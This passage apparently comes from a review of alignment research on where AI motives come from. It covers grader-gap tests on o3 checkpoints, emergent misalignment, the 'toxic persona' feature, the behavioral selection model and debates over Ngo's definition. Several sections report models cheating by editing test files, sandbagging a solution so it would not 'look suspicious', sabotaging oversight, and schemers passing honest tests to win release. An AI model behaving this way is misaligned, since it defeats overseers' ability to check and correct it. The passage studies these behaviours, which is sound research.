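The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the story about a ruthless grader doesn't explain the 87%. The copy given that story had also learned that OpenAI's leadership regarded honesty as essential, but this made hardly any difference. The documents had a large effect on the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The late checkpoint seems to have been influenced more by what the grader rewarded than by what the leadership valued.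 The early checkpoint became more honest with either set of documents, and the researchers suspect this may be because both sets talk so much about honesty.

### How far to trust the grader gap

To check the measure on models with known motives, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap over the user was 81 points on comprehensions. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model's training and starting point, since it had learned its role less well than the other two and had initially favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible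 because the error shrank as they added training data, but the measure still only partly passed the check.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a better one. It had separately trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their programs. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing that wouldn't explain these results. The model had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

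There are still several reasons for caution. The rise during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programs. Nearly every figure comes from one altered copy, although the results stayed within 6 points of each other when the researchers trained a smaller model five times on slightly different samples of documents. The extra training might also have changed the models in ways nobody looked for. A gap near zero in a new model would be particularly hard to interpret. It could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work, since it took a lot of trial and error to produce documents that affected behaviour at all.

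Evidence from newer models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model internally represents more exploitable training tasks differently from less exploitable ones. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, which is good evidence that this representation was influencing its behaviour. In June 2026, METR, which tests frontier models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested in the same setup. Cheating alone is weaker evidence about motive, because a model can cheat out of habit.

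### From bad code to bad character

Other experiments have produced motives that the training neither rewarded nor demonstrated. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a version of the Qwen model made for coding. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the insecure code was presented as educational.

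The educational version is the most informative part of the experiment. A teacher who writes insecure code for a security lesson is being helpful, but an assistant who slips it into an unsuspecting customer's program is not. The model seems to have learned more from what the code implied about its author than from the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced it by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in models that had never had safety training, so it isn't just the loss of safety training.

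Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang's team trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned in several of the areas they tried. This is surprising because a reward is only a number, and it carries much less information than a set of 6,000 bad answers about the sort of assistant that would write them. If such a reward can make a model broadly malicious, the network probably already contained something like a malicious character.

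The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, each of which may correspond to a recognisable idea. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training, amplified each one in the original GPT-4o, and kept the 10 that did most to control misbehaviour. The most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the models trained by reinforcement learning also mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona.

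These results support a different account of where a language model's motives come from. In this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people while learning to predict text, and later training selects among these characters instead of building a new one. A commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* described the pre-trained model as a "prior over personas" that fine-tuning narrows.

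Here is how this could work, with invented numbers. Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the model will act as a careful assistant rather than a malicious one, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely to write insecure code. Each example of insecure code doubles the odds of malice, so after ten examples they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If the user has asked for insecure code for a lesson, both characters would write it, so the odds don't change.

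Real models change only partly. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports, so most answers were still fine. The simple version of this account also can't easily explain a result in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned with the insecure code, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, and it is hard to see how an ordinary list of numbers could suggest a villain.

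Wang and colleagues tried to control a model's misbehaviour with a single feature. Their attempt could easily have failed, which partly answers the complaint that claims about personas are unfalsifiable. People and another AI model named the feature "toxic persona" after looking at the texts that most activate it. The experiment shows that the feature controls a range of bad behaviour, but not that the model has anything as unified as a character.

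The misalignment was also easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely after training on insecure code. That would make sense if the helpful character had been available all along, but it doesn't seem much like a person's values, which seldom change after so few examples. The misalignment may also not be entirely gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide it, so that a model might pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a trigger appears in its context.

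### Does cheating spread?

Developers don't deliberately train their products on insecure code, but they sometimes reward cheating by accident. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for real products. Højmark and colleagues cite that study as finding that a model rewarded for cheating can become misaligned on prompts unrelated to the tasks it cheated on.

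Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. Their models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Those behaviors are serious, though they are closer to cheating than bank robbery is. In both studies, the effects of learning to cheat spread beyond the tasks where cheating was rewarded, but they spread further in one study than in the other.

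One remedy, *inoculation prompting*, follows the same logic as the educational version of the insecure code. Developers change the instructions during training to permit the behaviour they expect to reward unintentionally. A model that exploits a faulty test because it was told it could is following instructions, so the reward strengthens obedience rather than a willingness to cheat. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour.

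### Which motives does training favour?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to put the competing predictions about AI motives into one framework. They picture a model's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does, such as the trash-grabbing habit from Turner's essay. For each pattern, they ask whether the actions it causes in training would lead training to strengthen it.

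They apply this to a coding model whose reward depends partly on how many tests its programs pass. Suppose 5 of 100 tests are faulty, so that a correct program fails them. A model that cares about correct programs passes 95, while one that cares about reward works out what the faulty tests require and passes all 100. Training therefore favours the model that cares about reward over the one the developers wanted, and will do so whenever the reward is imperfect.

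A model can also get to 100 without wanting reward. A *schemer*, which wants something else in the long run and needs to get through training to obtain it, will pass every test. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe a *kludge*, a collection of smaller motives that happen to add up to the same behaviour, such as liking correct code, liking to see tests pass and liking to flatter the reward model. These models behave differently only in other situations, such as an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful.

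| | In training | In an honest test | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward-seeker** | full marks | takes the reward | may act as though training continues |
| **Influence-seeker**, which wants to stay in use | full marks | behaves well to keep its cover | depends on what keeps it in use |
| **Schemer** | full marks | has reason to behave well | tries to gain lasting power |
| **Kludge** | full marks | depends on the motives | depends on the motives, but may act much as in training |

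The table also suggests that testing models and retraining the ones that fail could leave developers with fewer reward-seekers but a larger share of schemers, unless they can detect schemers too. Honest tests catch reward-seekers, but a competent schemer has a strong reason to pass them because it wants the developers to release it.

A kludge is the closest thing here to a collection of shards. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model at Anthropic that was motivated to cheat when writing code but behaved well in conversation. Whether training tends to produce kludges depends largely on how varied the training is. On an unfamiliar task, a kludge may have no motive that applies, while a reward-seeker can work out what will score well. Training on a wide range of tasks therefore favours the reward-seeker's more general motive. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then a few narrow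 motives would be enough.

When the late o3 checkpoint learned from documents that graders liked single quotation marks, it tended to follow the new preference. A fixed liking for passing tests wouldn't explain this. A large grader gap is therefore evidence against a pure kludge, but it doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer.

The motivations a model ends up with depend on its starting point as well as on selection. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this loosely to Bayesian inference, as in the example of the 99-to-1 odds, where the final answer depends on the starting point as well as on the evidence. A language model's starting point includes everything it learned from text, and they think this still has a lot of influence on current models. Many models probably finish training without discovering some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, just as AlphaStar would never have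 found its million-point glitch.

The framework also works badly if the order of events matters a lot. A model that is caught cheating in a certain way early in training may never try it again, even if a subtler version would have earned high reward later. Shard theorists expect this kind of history to be important, and Mallen and Shlegeris agree that their approach wouldn't help much if it is. A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the framework also ignores what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which might matter more than anything else. Soares raised the same difficulty about the robot that was supposed to love diamonds.

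### Turner's two claims, tested

The weak claim, that a learner trained with reward need not have reward as its goal, has held up well. The coin-game program ran to the right, and the other program collected keys it didn't need. The key collecting is hard to explain if reward is a learner's goal by definition. Wang and colleagues add that a model can acquire new motives from examples alone, without reward.

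The strong claim, that learners usually won't make reward their main goal, is harder to defend than it was in 2022. The results for o3 are what you would expect if the claim became less true as reinforcement learning continued. On the promise test, the late checkpoint mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded, even when the company that made it wanted something else. Chan predicted roughly this when he argued that fewer things correlate with reward as tasks become more varied.

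This evidence falls short of refuting the strong claim. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so they differed from the o3 that people used. The effect varied across tasks, and some of it may have been instrumental. Turner's prediction about systems that choose extra reward over their task also still stands. Although 87% is above his threshold of 70%, the model had been through an unusual extra round of training, it broke its promise in order to *finish* its task, and it never interfered with the reward signal.

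A shard theorist could reply that pleasing the grader is just another shard, active in situations that look like graded coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues would partly agree, since they treat reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on the situation rather than as a fixed trait. The emergent misalignment results weaken this reply, because training in one narrow area changed behaviour in unrelated areas. That can happen when a network uses the same weights in different contexts, but shard theory didn't predict which motives would spread or how far. And if a grader-pleasing shard is active whenever a model classifies its situation as possibly graded, it is hard to distinguish from having reward as the main goal, at least in a model that was graded throughout its training.

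## Does the work meet the definition?

A theory can be wrong and still be alignment research, so the evidence against Turner's strong claim doesn't settle whether shard theory meets Ngo's definition. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo asks whether research on AI focuses on worst-case misbehaviour, cognition or both.

The table applies these criteria to six kinds of work. The verdicts are this report's, not Ngo's. The last case is an invented experiment in which researchers reward one language model for every polite reply and another for every tenth one. They then stop the rewards and count how many replies each model gives before it turns rude.

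| Work | Does it study cognition? | Worst-case focus? | About AI? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shard theory's conceptual posts** | Partly: some claims are about internal structure, others only about what training leads to | Mostly no: they explain ordinary learning | Yes, and about people | Partly qualifies, under "or" |
| **Edits to the maze network's goal representations** | Yes: researchers found and changed numbers inside the network | No: the worst outcome is missed cheese | Yes | Qualifies under "or" |
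| **The grader-gap study** | Yes, if behavioural evidence about beliefs counts | Yes, in its purpose | Yes | Qualifies under "or" and "and" |
| **Research on the brain's learning rule** | Partly: it explains how motives change, not which ones result | No | No | Doesn't qualify |
| **Research on the brain's innate reward function** | Yes, when it explains what people come to want | Yes in Byrnes's programme, rarely elsewhere | Only when someone applies it to AI | Byrnes's programme qualifies under "or" and "and"; the neuroscience alone doesn't |
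| **The politeness experiment** | No | No | Yes | Doesn't qualify |

Højmark and colleagues ran the grader-gap study because they expect reward-seekers to go wrong where oversight is missing or flawed. It is therefore more than average-case research, although it measured how often models did various things on ordinary tasks. They mention an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model with a motive like that could do great harm even if its average score hardly changed.

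Byrnes's programme counts as AI research because he asks, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, what code would give a brain-like AGI good motives towards people. Nobody has built such an AGI, but agent foundations, which Ngo puts in the corner of his table, mostly doesn't study existing systems either. A study of the cells that control parenting in mice does not count as AI research, though Byrnes might find it very useful, because it is about mice.

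### When is research on reward behaviourist?

Research on how reward shapes an AI's behaviour can be much like Skinner's experiments, in which he rewarded animals and recorded what they did. Ngo wants alignment researchers to move away from this kind of work.

He also says that machine learning's behaviourists assume AI systems run on "bundles of heuristics", and he has complained that shard theory mostly restates this assumption. That doesn't necessarily make shard theory behaviourist, although the two remarks together seem to imply it. The assumption is itself a claim about what is inside the network, and the people who make it are behaviourists because they treat it as a reason not to look. Someone who tries to find the heuristics and work out how they interact is studying cognition, even if the network turns out to be a bundle of heuristics.

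So shard theory meets the definition only where it makes claims about internal structure. One such claim is that a baby turns around because her world model places juice behind her. The claim that reward makes a baby more likely to reach for juice doesn't qualify, because it describes only behavior, and Skinner could have made it too.

Four of the nine theses that Chan found in shard theory are clearly of the second kind: that a learner consists of shards, that most shards concern things in its world model, that they bid for plans, and that the ones that plan ahead take control. Most of the others are about what training leads to, including the thesis that designers can reliably shape values through the schedule of rewards. If someone found a schedule that always produced kind AI systems but had no idea why it worked, the discovery wouldn't be cognitivist research. It could qualify only through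 a worst-case focus, for example if someone showed that the schedule prevented rare betrayals. Most of shard theory's practical promise rests on the thesis about reward schedules, even though it is one of those that fit the definition least well.

Researchers can also study cognition while recording only behaviour. In the salt experiment, they watched rats approach and nibble a lever, and concluded that the rats remembered a taste. Højmark and colleagues similarly infer a model's cognition from its behaviour. Their definition requires a reward-seeker to represent its grader and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so reliably earning high reward isn't enough.

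Reading a model's written reasoning can miss things, although it looks more like studying the model's cognition. On tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some cases, they acted on the grader's preferences without writing about them. Changing the models' beliefs and watching the effect can catch these cases too.

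On a stricter reading of Ngo, only studies of a network's internal activity are cognitivist. The grader-gap study would then fail the "and" version of the definition but still meet the "or" version, because it focuses on the worst case. The politeness experiment, by contrast, could become a study of cognition with the same equipment if the researchers used it to find out whether one model had learned that users like politeness and the other that graders do.

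### Does research on people count yet?

Ngo leaves the study of biological minds to a later science, so dopamine research doesn't meet the definition for now, no matter how much it reveals about what goes on inside an animal.

The "two-body" amendment from the reviewer of his post would immediately count some neuroscience as alignment research, though less than you might expect, because it is meant to clear up people's confusion about what they prefer. Finding out whether dopamine signals are prospective or retrospective doesn't clear up that confusion. A map of innate rewards would be more useful, because it would help explain what people want and why some of their wants conflict.

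Others who stress the human side have different research in mind. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems. Researchers have hardly examined these judgements, they say. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement, plural and contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and work that people lack the expertise to check. Only the second is about values, and it concerns disagreement over them, not how people acquire them. Someone could therefore agree that alignment is largely a human problem and still see no need to study how children come to care about other people.

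### Should "and/or" mean "and"?

If "and/or" means "and", only the grader-gap study and Byrnes's programme meet Ngo's definition. The definition would then exclude the maze edits, although they are the clearest example so far of finding a goal inside a network and changing what the network pursues. It would also exclude AI control. A definition that excludes so much of what alignment researchers do is hard to defend, and Ngo probably didn't intend it.

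"Or" makes more sense for deciding what counts, and "and" for deciding how close a piece of work is to the centre of the field. But "or" is a fairly low bar for research on value formation to pass. A study of how the maze network represents wall colour would also pass, since it would be about an AI's cognition, even if nobody could think of a use for it.

### How a system learns, and what it comes to want

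Ngo doubts that most research on optimizers will explain much about the models they produce. In *15. Conclusion*, Byrnes makes a similar distinction within neuroscience, ranking the question of what the brain rewards far above the question of how it learns.

Byrnes makes the same complaint about computer science. He says reinforcement learning researchers have always been much more interested in how to maximise a reward function than in what the reward function should be. He can think of a few ideas for designing one, such as rewarding curiosity, adding small rewards for progress, and using someone's behaviour to infer what they want, but he would like dozens more.

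Ngo and Byrnes therefore both think researchers pay too much attention to how a system learns and too little to what it comes to want. But they make slightly different distinctions. Ngo separates the training process from the trained model, while Byrnes separates the learning algorithm from the reward function. The reward function is part of the training process, and it differs from the learner's values. For example, if you knew that a child's brain rewarded her for being praised, you still wouldn't know whether she would become honest or just learn to look honest.

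You would also need to know something about how she learns. Suppose her parents praised her all 10 times she told a difficult truth, and 30 times for other things. As with the bell and the food, a forward-looking brain would link honesty firmly with praise, and a backward-looking brain would link them much less firmly. Her reward function and history are the same in both cases, but she might end up caring about honesty to a different degree.

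Byrnes describes questions A and B as "more-or-less independent". That is true for an experimenter who only wants to study learning, but less so for someone who wants to predict values from rewards, because that requires part of the answer to A. This is the best argument for counting some research on the learning rule as alignment research, though it applies only to the parts that affect which values a learner acquires.

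Research on optimizers can cross Ngo's line in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Today's optimizers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli are working on an optimizer whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, and they want to see whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions even when misaligned ones are simpler.

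This is a question about the resulting model, so the project seems to be an exception to Ngo's rule, which covers most but not all research on optimizers. The project also shows why he has the rule, because it will test whether a change to the network's design speeds up training and improves performance, and those results could be useful to anyone who trains a model for any purpose.

### Could studying the brain's learning rule do harm?

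Byrnes gives research on the learning rule minus five stars because of the threat he describes in *My AGI safety research*. If he is right, a correct and detailed account of the brain's learning algorithm would remove one of the main obstacles to building a kind of AI he expects to be ruthless. He wants people to find out whether and how they can use such an AI safely, long before anyone can build it.

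He applies the same rule to his own work. He would like someone to check whether his claims about the brain are true, but he gives that project only three stars. He deducts one star because he is already confident in his claims, and another because parts of the project come uncomfortably close to working out the learning algorithm.

The reviewer of Ngo's post has a more general version of this worry. The reviewer thinks it is better to begin with the parts of a theory of agents that don't immediately let people build agents, just as someone assembling a dangerous machine should, if possible, put in the dangerous parts last. But the reviewer also thinks AI may now be advancing too fast for anyone to be that patient, unless campaigns to pause it are very successful.

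The risk depends partly on whether Byrnes is right that language models will level off. If they don't, companies may build AGI without caring how the cortex works. The risk also depends on what a study finds. Schultz and his co-authors explained their dopamine recordings with an equation from computer science, so engineers didn't learn a new algorithm from the result. A discovery that the brain uses a different and better method would be riskier. The studies that reveal the most about the brain's learning rule are also the most likely to help someone build it.

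Neuroscientists will keep studying question A whatever alignment researchers decide, so an alignment researcher who avoids the subject probably prevents very little harm. But it is also hard to argue that alignment funders should pay for more of this work, since plenty of it will happen without them.

Research on reward functions also carries risk. Byrnes gives the general study of how to design them four stars, and five only when researchers aim narrowly at alignment. A reward for curiosity, for instance, might only make an AI more capable.

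None of this affects the verdicts in the table. Agent foundations may carry the same risk, and Ngo still treats it as the central example of alignment research. The risk is a reason to be careful about doing or publishing research, but it doesn't change what the research is about. Research on the learning rules of artificial networks would belong next to optimization science, which is one step from scaling and three from agent foundations in Ngo's table.

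### The same cases under other definitions

Three of the rival definitions are clear enough to apply to the six cases. One commenter on Ngo's post would count any research whose main goal is to align AI. The reviewer would look for a precise explanation of a mechanism, as part of an approach that covers both people and AI. The LessWrong writer would look for properties of behaviour that are stable across situations.

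| Work | Main goal is to align AI | The reviewer's amendments | Stable properties of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shard theory's posts** | Yes | Partly: they cover both sides, but vaguely | Partly: they predict lasting values, but not which ones |
| **Maze edits** | Yes | Partly: a mechanism, but only on the AI side | Yes, on a small scale |
| **Grader-gap study** | Yes | Partly: precise, but only on the AI side | Yes: it tests whether good behaviour depends on the grader |
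| **Brain's learning rule** | Usually no | Partly: a mechanism, but only on the biological side | Only where it explains a stable trait |
| **Innate reward function** | Yes for Byrnes, no for most neuroscientists | Mostly, in Byrnes's programme: it covers both sides, but isn't yet precise | Yes: it might explain why nearly everyone wants company |
| **Politeness experiment** | Depends on the researchers | No: it explains nothing | Possibly |

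The answer changes the most for the politeness experiment. If the model that got a reward for every tenth reply stayed polite for longer in every kind of conversation, the researchers would have found a stable property of its behaviour. The LessWrong writer also cares about mechanisms, but could accept this finding as a start. Under Ngo's definition, the experiment would still be behaviourist, because nobody would have found out why the model stays polite.

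Under the commenter's test, if Byrnes and a neuroscientist with no interest in AI ran the same experiment on the hypothalamus, only Byrnes would be doing alignment research.

The maze edits and the grader-gap study fit the reviewer's version of the definition less well than Ngo's. The reviewer requires an approach to deal with both the human and the AI side, and neither study covers people much. It is probably fairest to read an approach as something that can consist of many studies, in which case each of these could supply half of one. The reviewer is also implicitly more patient with shard theory than its critics have been, accepting that vague work can be a good starting point if it eventually becomes precise. Shard theory hasn't yet, because it lacks a precise definition of a shard.

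A column for the effects of research would depend on who filled it in. Byrnes's entries would follow his star ratings, while someone who expects language models to reach AGI first might think that neither kind of brain research will have much effect, good or bad.

### What funders and surveys do

The Alignment Project, a fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and supported by governments, companies and charities, defines alignment research by its goal. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund accepts projects that address either of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Nearly all research on AI motivation, cognitivist or not, could come under the second question.

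The institute received more than 800 applications in the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, after assessing their relevance, feasibility, originality and usefulness and the ability of the teams. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study the rules and incentives around AI systems. Ngo would presumably class much of that work as behaviourist. The statistician Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct an AI whose bad behaviour resists correction, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute in the same coalition. His project examines how training changes a model's behaviour, so it isn't obviously cognitivist, but its concern with deceptive models gives it a worst-case focus.

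The fund also wants help from people who study the human mind. However, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda is about the mistakes people make when they supervise AI, and none of its questions is about how people come to be honest or kind. Its questions include whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether raters judge better after discussing a case, and how auditors can stay alert when almost everything they see is harmless.

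This doesn't mean that the institute rejects such research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that the list deliberately favours areas that the AI safety community underrates, and that the fund welcomes proposals from anyone who sees a connection between their field and its two questions. A neuroscientist who studies social instincts could have applied, but would have had to make the connection with little help from the agenda. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that applications are now closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

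Arb Research's 2025 review comes closer to Ngo's approach, since it uses a modified version of his table. It labels brain-like AGI safety "cognitive" and "worst-case", the same labels it gives to agent foundations. "Cognitive" matches the verdict on Byrnes's programme in the first table. "Worst-case" refers to how hard alignment will be, so it doesn't show that Byrnes studies rare misbehaviour.

The review also has an entry, *Human inductive biases*, on research into connections between human and machine learning. The researchers hope that understanding how humans learn trust and honesty will let them teach both to AI systems. Arb Research labels this approach "cognitive" and "pessimistic", which is one step below the worst case. Judging by their titles, most of the papers in the entry are about how machines see and make decisions, so the research is still some way from that goal.

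Other labels in the review also depend on how it groups the work. The review calls research on emergent misalignment "behavioural" and lists Miles Wang, the lead author of OpenAI's "toxic persona" study, among the researchers in that area. But it also lists the study under model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training), which it calls "cognitive". Both labels are fair, since Wang's team measured bad behaviour and then found an internal feature that controlled it.

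The grader-gap study came out after the review's cut-off date of November 2025. Several of its authors appear in the entry on tests for scheming, which the review labels "behavioural" and "engineering", so a future edition might well put the study there. That placement would fit the stricter reading of Ngo, on which tests of behaviour don't count as research on cognition. But the review gives the labels "cognitive" and "worst-case" to developmental interpretability, the search for structures that form inside a network during training. Research on the learning process can therefore get the highest labels when it is about what forms in the model.

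Arb Research found its material by searching for papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and for work by about 120 AI safety researchers and posts on the field's forums. This search would rarely turn up a paper on dopamine, so its absence doesn't show how the compilers would classify it. They warn readers not to take an omission as strong evidence that the work is irrelevant.

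Recognition as part of the field hasn't brought in many researchers. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 5 people work full-time on brain-like AGI safety and 4 on human inductive biases, compared with more than 500 on the routine improvement of models' behaviour at AI companies. Byrnes cites a figure of about $150 million a year for all AGI safety work, nearly all of which goes to language models and governance. He guesses that well under 1% of the total, or less than $1.5 million, goes to technical alignment research unrelated to language models.

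He adds that any such total depends on what you count. Some people would include all of Anthropic's spending, which he puts at $5 billion a year and rising, while others would be horrified by that.

Researchers can sometimes choose their own label. Byrnes lists the study of human social instincts under problems that "look like normal neuroscience", for readers whose boss or tenure committee thinks AGI safety is stupid. But he advises against bending a project to please a funder with other aims. He once looked into doing this himself, and decided he got more done by blogging about AGI safety in the little free time he had alongside a full-time job and two small children.

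## Is the work too indirect to help with frontier systems?

Only a few people work full-time on brain-like AGI safety or on the links between human and machine learning, and some critics would say that is enough. A company training a language model this year may gain little from knowing how a child comes to care about her friends.

There are four main reasons to think the work is too indirect. Frontier models may get most of their dispositions from text, whereas animals get theirs largely from reward. Nobody has shown how to turn the evidence about people into a training method. Time may be short, in which case work on current models should come first. And the theories may be too loose to test. Most of the people who have made these points were criticizing alignment theory in general or research on language models' personas, not work on value formation.

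### Text or reward?

According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, Owain Evans, who co-discovered emergent misalignment, guesses that most of a model's sophisticated agency works through personas rather than through an alien agent hidden underneath, which people in the field call a "shoggoth". If Evans is right, a model's motives come mostly from characters in its training text, and a theory of how reward builds motives from nothing would miss most of what matters. But he wasn't criticising research on value formation, and he allows that reward hacking may be an exception, caused by a drive to maximise reward that is not fully part of the assistant persona.

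Byrnes comes closer to making this criticism, though of his own work. In *My AGI safety research*, he says that aligning brain-like AGI has somewhat more in common with aligning the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning today's language models. He has also said that most of the literature on aligning language models doesn't apply to the systems he worries about. Presumably, much of his work doesn't apply to language models either.

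This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. The grader gap in o3 grew during that kind of training. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it could not identify a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models over time. It suspects that changes to its reinforcement learning and alignment training environments caused the decline. This is a company's hypothesis about its own products, and many things change from one model to the next. If it is correct, later training still considerably affects the dispositions of a model already trained on much of the internet.

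Pope instead answers that people don't get all their values from reward either. On AXRP, he divided human values into two parts. One is a tendency for decent plans to come to mind first. Someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out, but probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. The other part is a preference between plans once we have thought of them. Pope sees counterparts to both in deep learning. A model trained on many rescue stories will also tend to generate plans involving firefighters, and reward can then change which plans it favours.

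On this view, the dispute is about proportions, which may shift as reinforcement learning grows. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* argues that such training, and whatever follows it, would have to stretch Claude's persona into a superintelligent one, and that the result would not have the mixture of values that people would have if they could choose how to grow up. A reader replied that people who set out to enhance their own intelligence would also lack a kind superintelligence to imitate. Another commenter expected reinforcement learning to expand the existing character rather than create a new agent from scratch. Whichever of them is right, how years of reward affect a character is a question about value formation.

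An experiment could separate the influence of pre-training text from that of rewards. Researchers would train copies of one pre-trained model with different rewards, and different pre-trained models with the same rewards. The objection would hold if the models' motives mostly followed the text they had read, and fail if they mostly followed the rewards. The o3 study covers a small part of this, since it compared one model at different stages of a single run.

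### Preparing for another kind of AI

Byrnes gives two answers when people ask why he doesn't work on language models. His "diplomatic" answer is that AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows what kind of algorithm it will use, and safety researchers should prepare for several possibilities. His "undiplomatic" answer is that he expects language models to level off. He thinks they will become more impressive as tools but never amount to "a new intelligent species" able to run things without us.

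You can accept the diplomatic answer while thinking Byrnes is probably wrong about language models. Suppose there is a 10% chance that brain-like AGI arrives first. He guesses that well under 1% of AGI safety funding goes to technical work on anything other than language models. Funding shouldn't simply match probabilities, because money may achieve less in one area than in another, but a mismatch of more than ten to one deserves some attention.

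Byrnes has revised his undiplomatic answer, which he set out in 2023 in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. In June 2026 he added a note regretting the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since Stockfish 18 crushes Stockfish 17, but they aren't going to take over the world. He added that they would be stuck at 50% forever on a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. He now says that language models may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at certain others, and that this will stop them from transforming the world.

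Dropping the word was sensible. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of general capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which doesn't look like levelling off. The revised claim is harder to check because it depends on what the "other things" are. Some apparent weaknesses have disappeared quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, and by September a newer model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up. Byrnes had not predicted that these puzzles would stay hard, so the result doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to be wary of claims about what language models will never do.

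In a June 2026 discussion, he said that language models are, and always will be, worse than people at the kind of research that invents a new paradigm in AI. He expects them to help with it in the way that GitHub and programming libraries do. He counts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as part of what a language model is, so his claim also covers models given more of that training. He would clearly be wrong if a language model came up with a successor to language models and no person had supplied the main idea. This may not be settled soon, because he guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, or possibly more or less.

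Byrnes has never published his full case against language models, partly because he thinks that if it is right, it could help someone build dangerous AI sooner. As a result, other researchers can't check his reasoning and have to judge it by any predictions he makes.

Byrnes might also be right that a new paradigm is coming but wrong about how different it will be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* presents the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning to chatbots, and discusses where AGI would branch off. It argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks and will probably use deep learning. Byrnes points out that the brain's networks aren't "deep" in the technical sense, and says experts disagree about whether the differences matter. If the next kind of AI is closely related to language models, we should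 learn more about each from research on the other, and Byrnes's work would be less indirect than his forecast implies.

### From human evidence to a method

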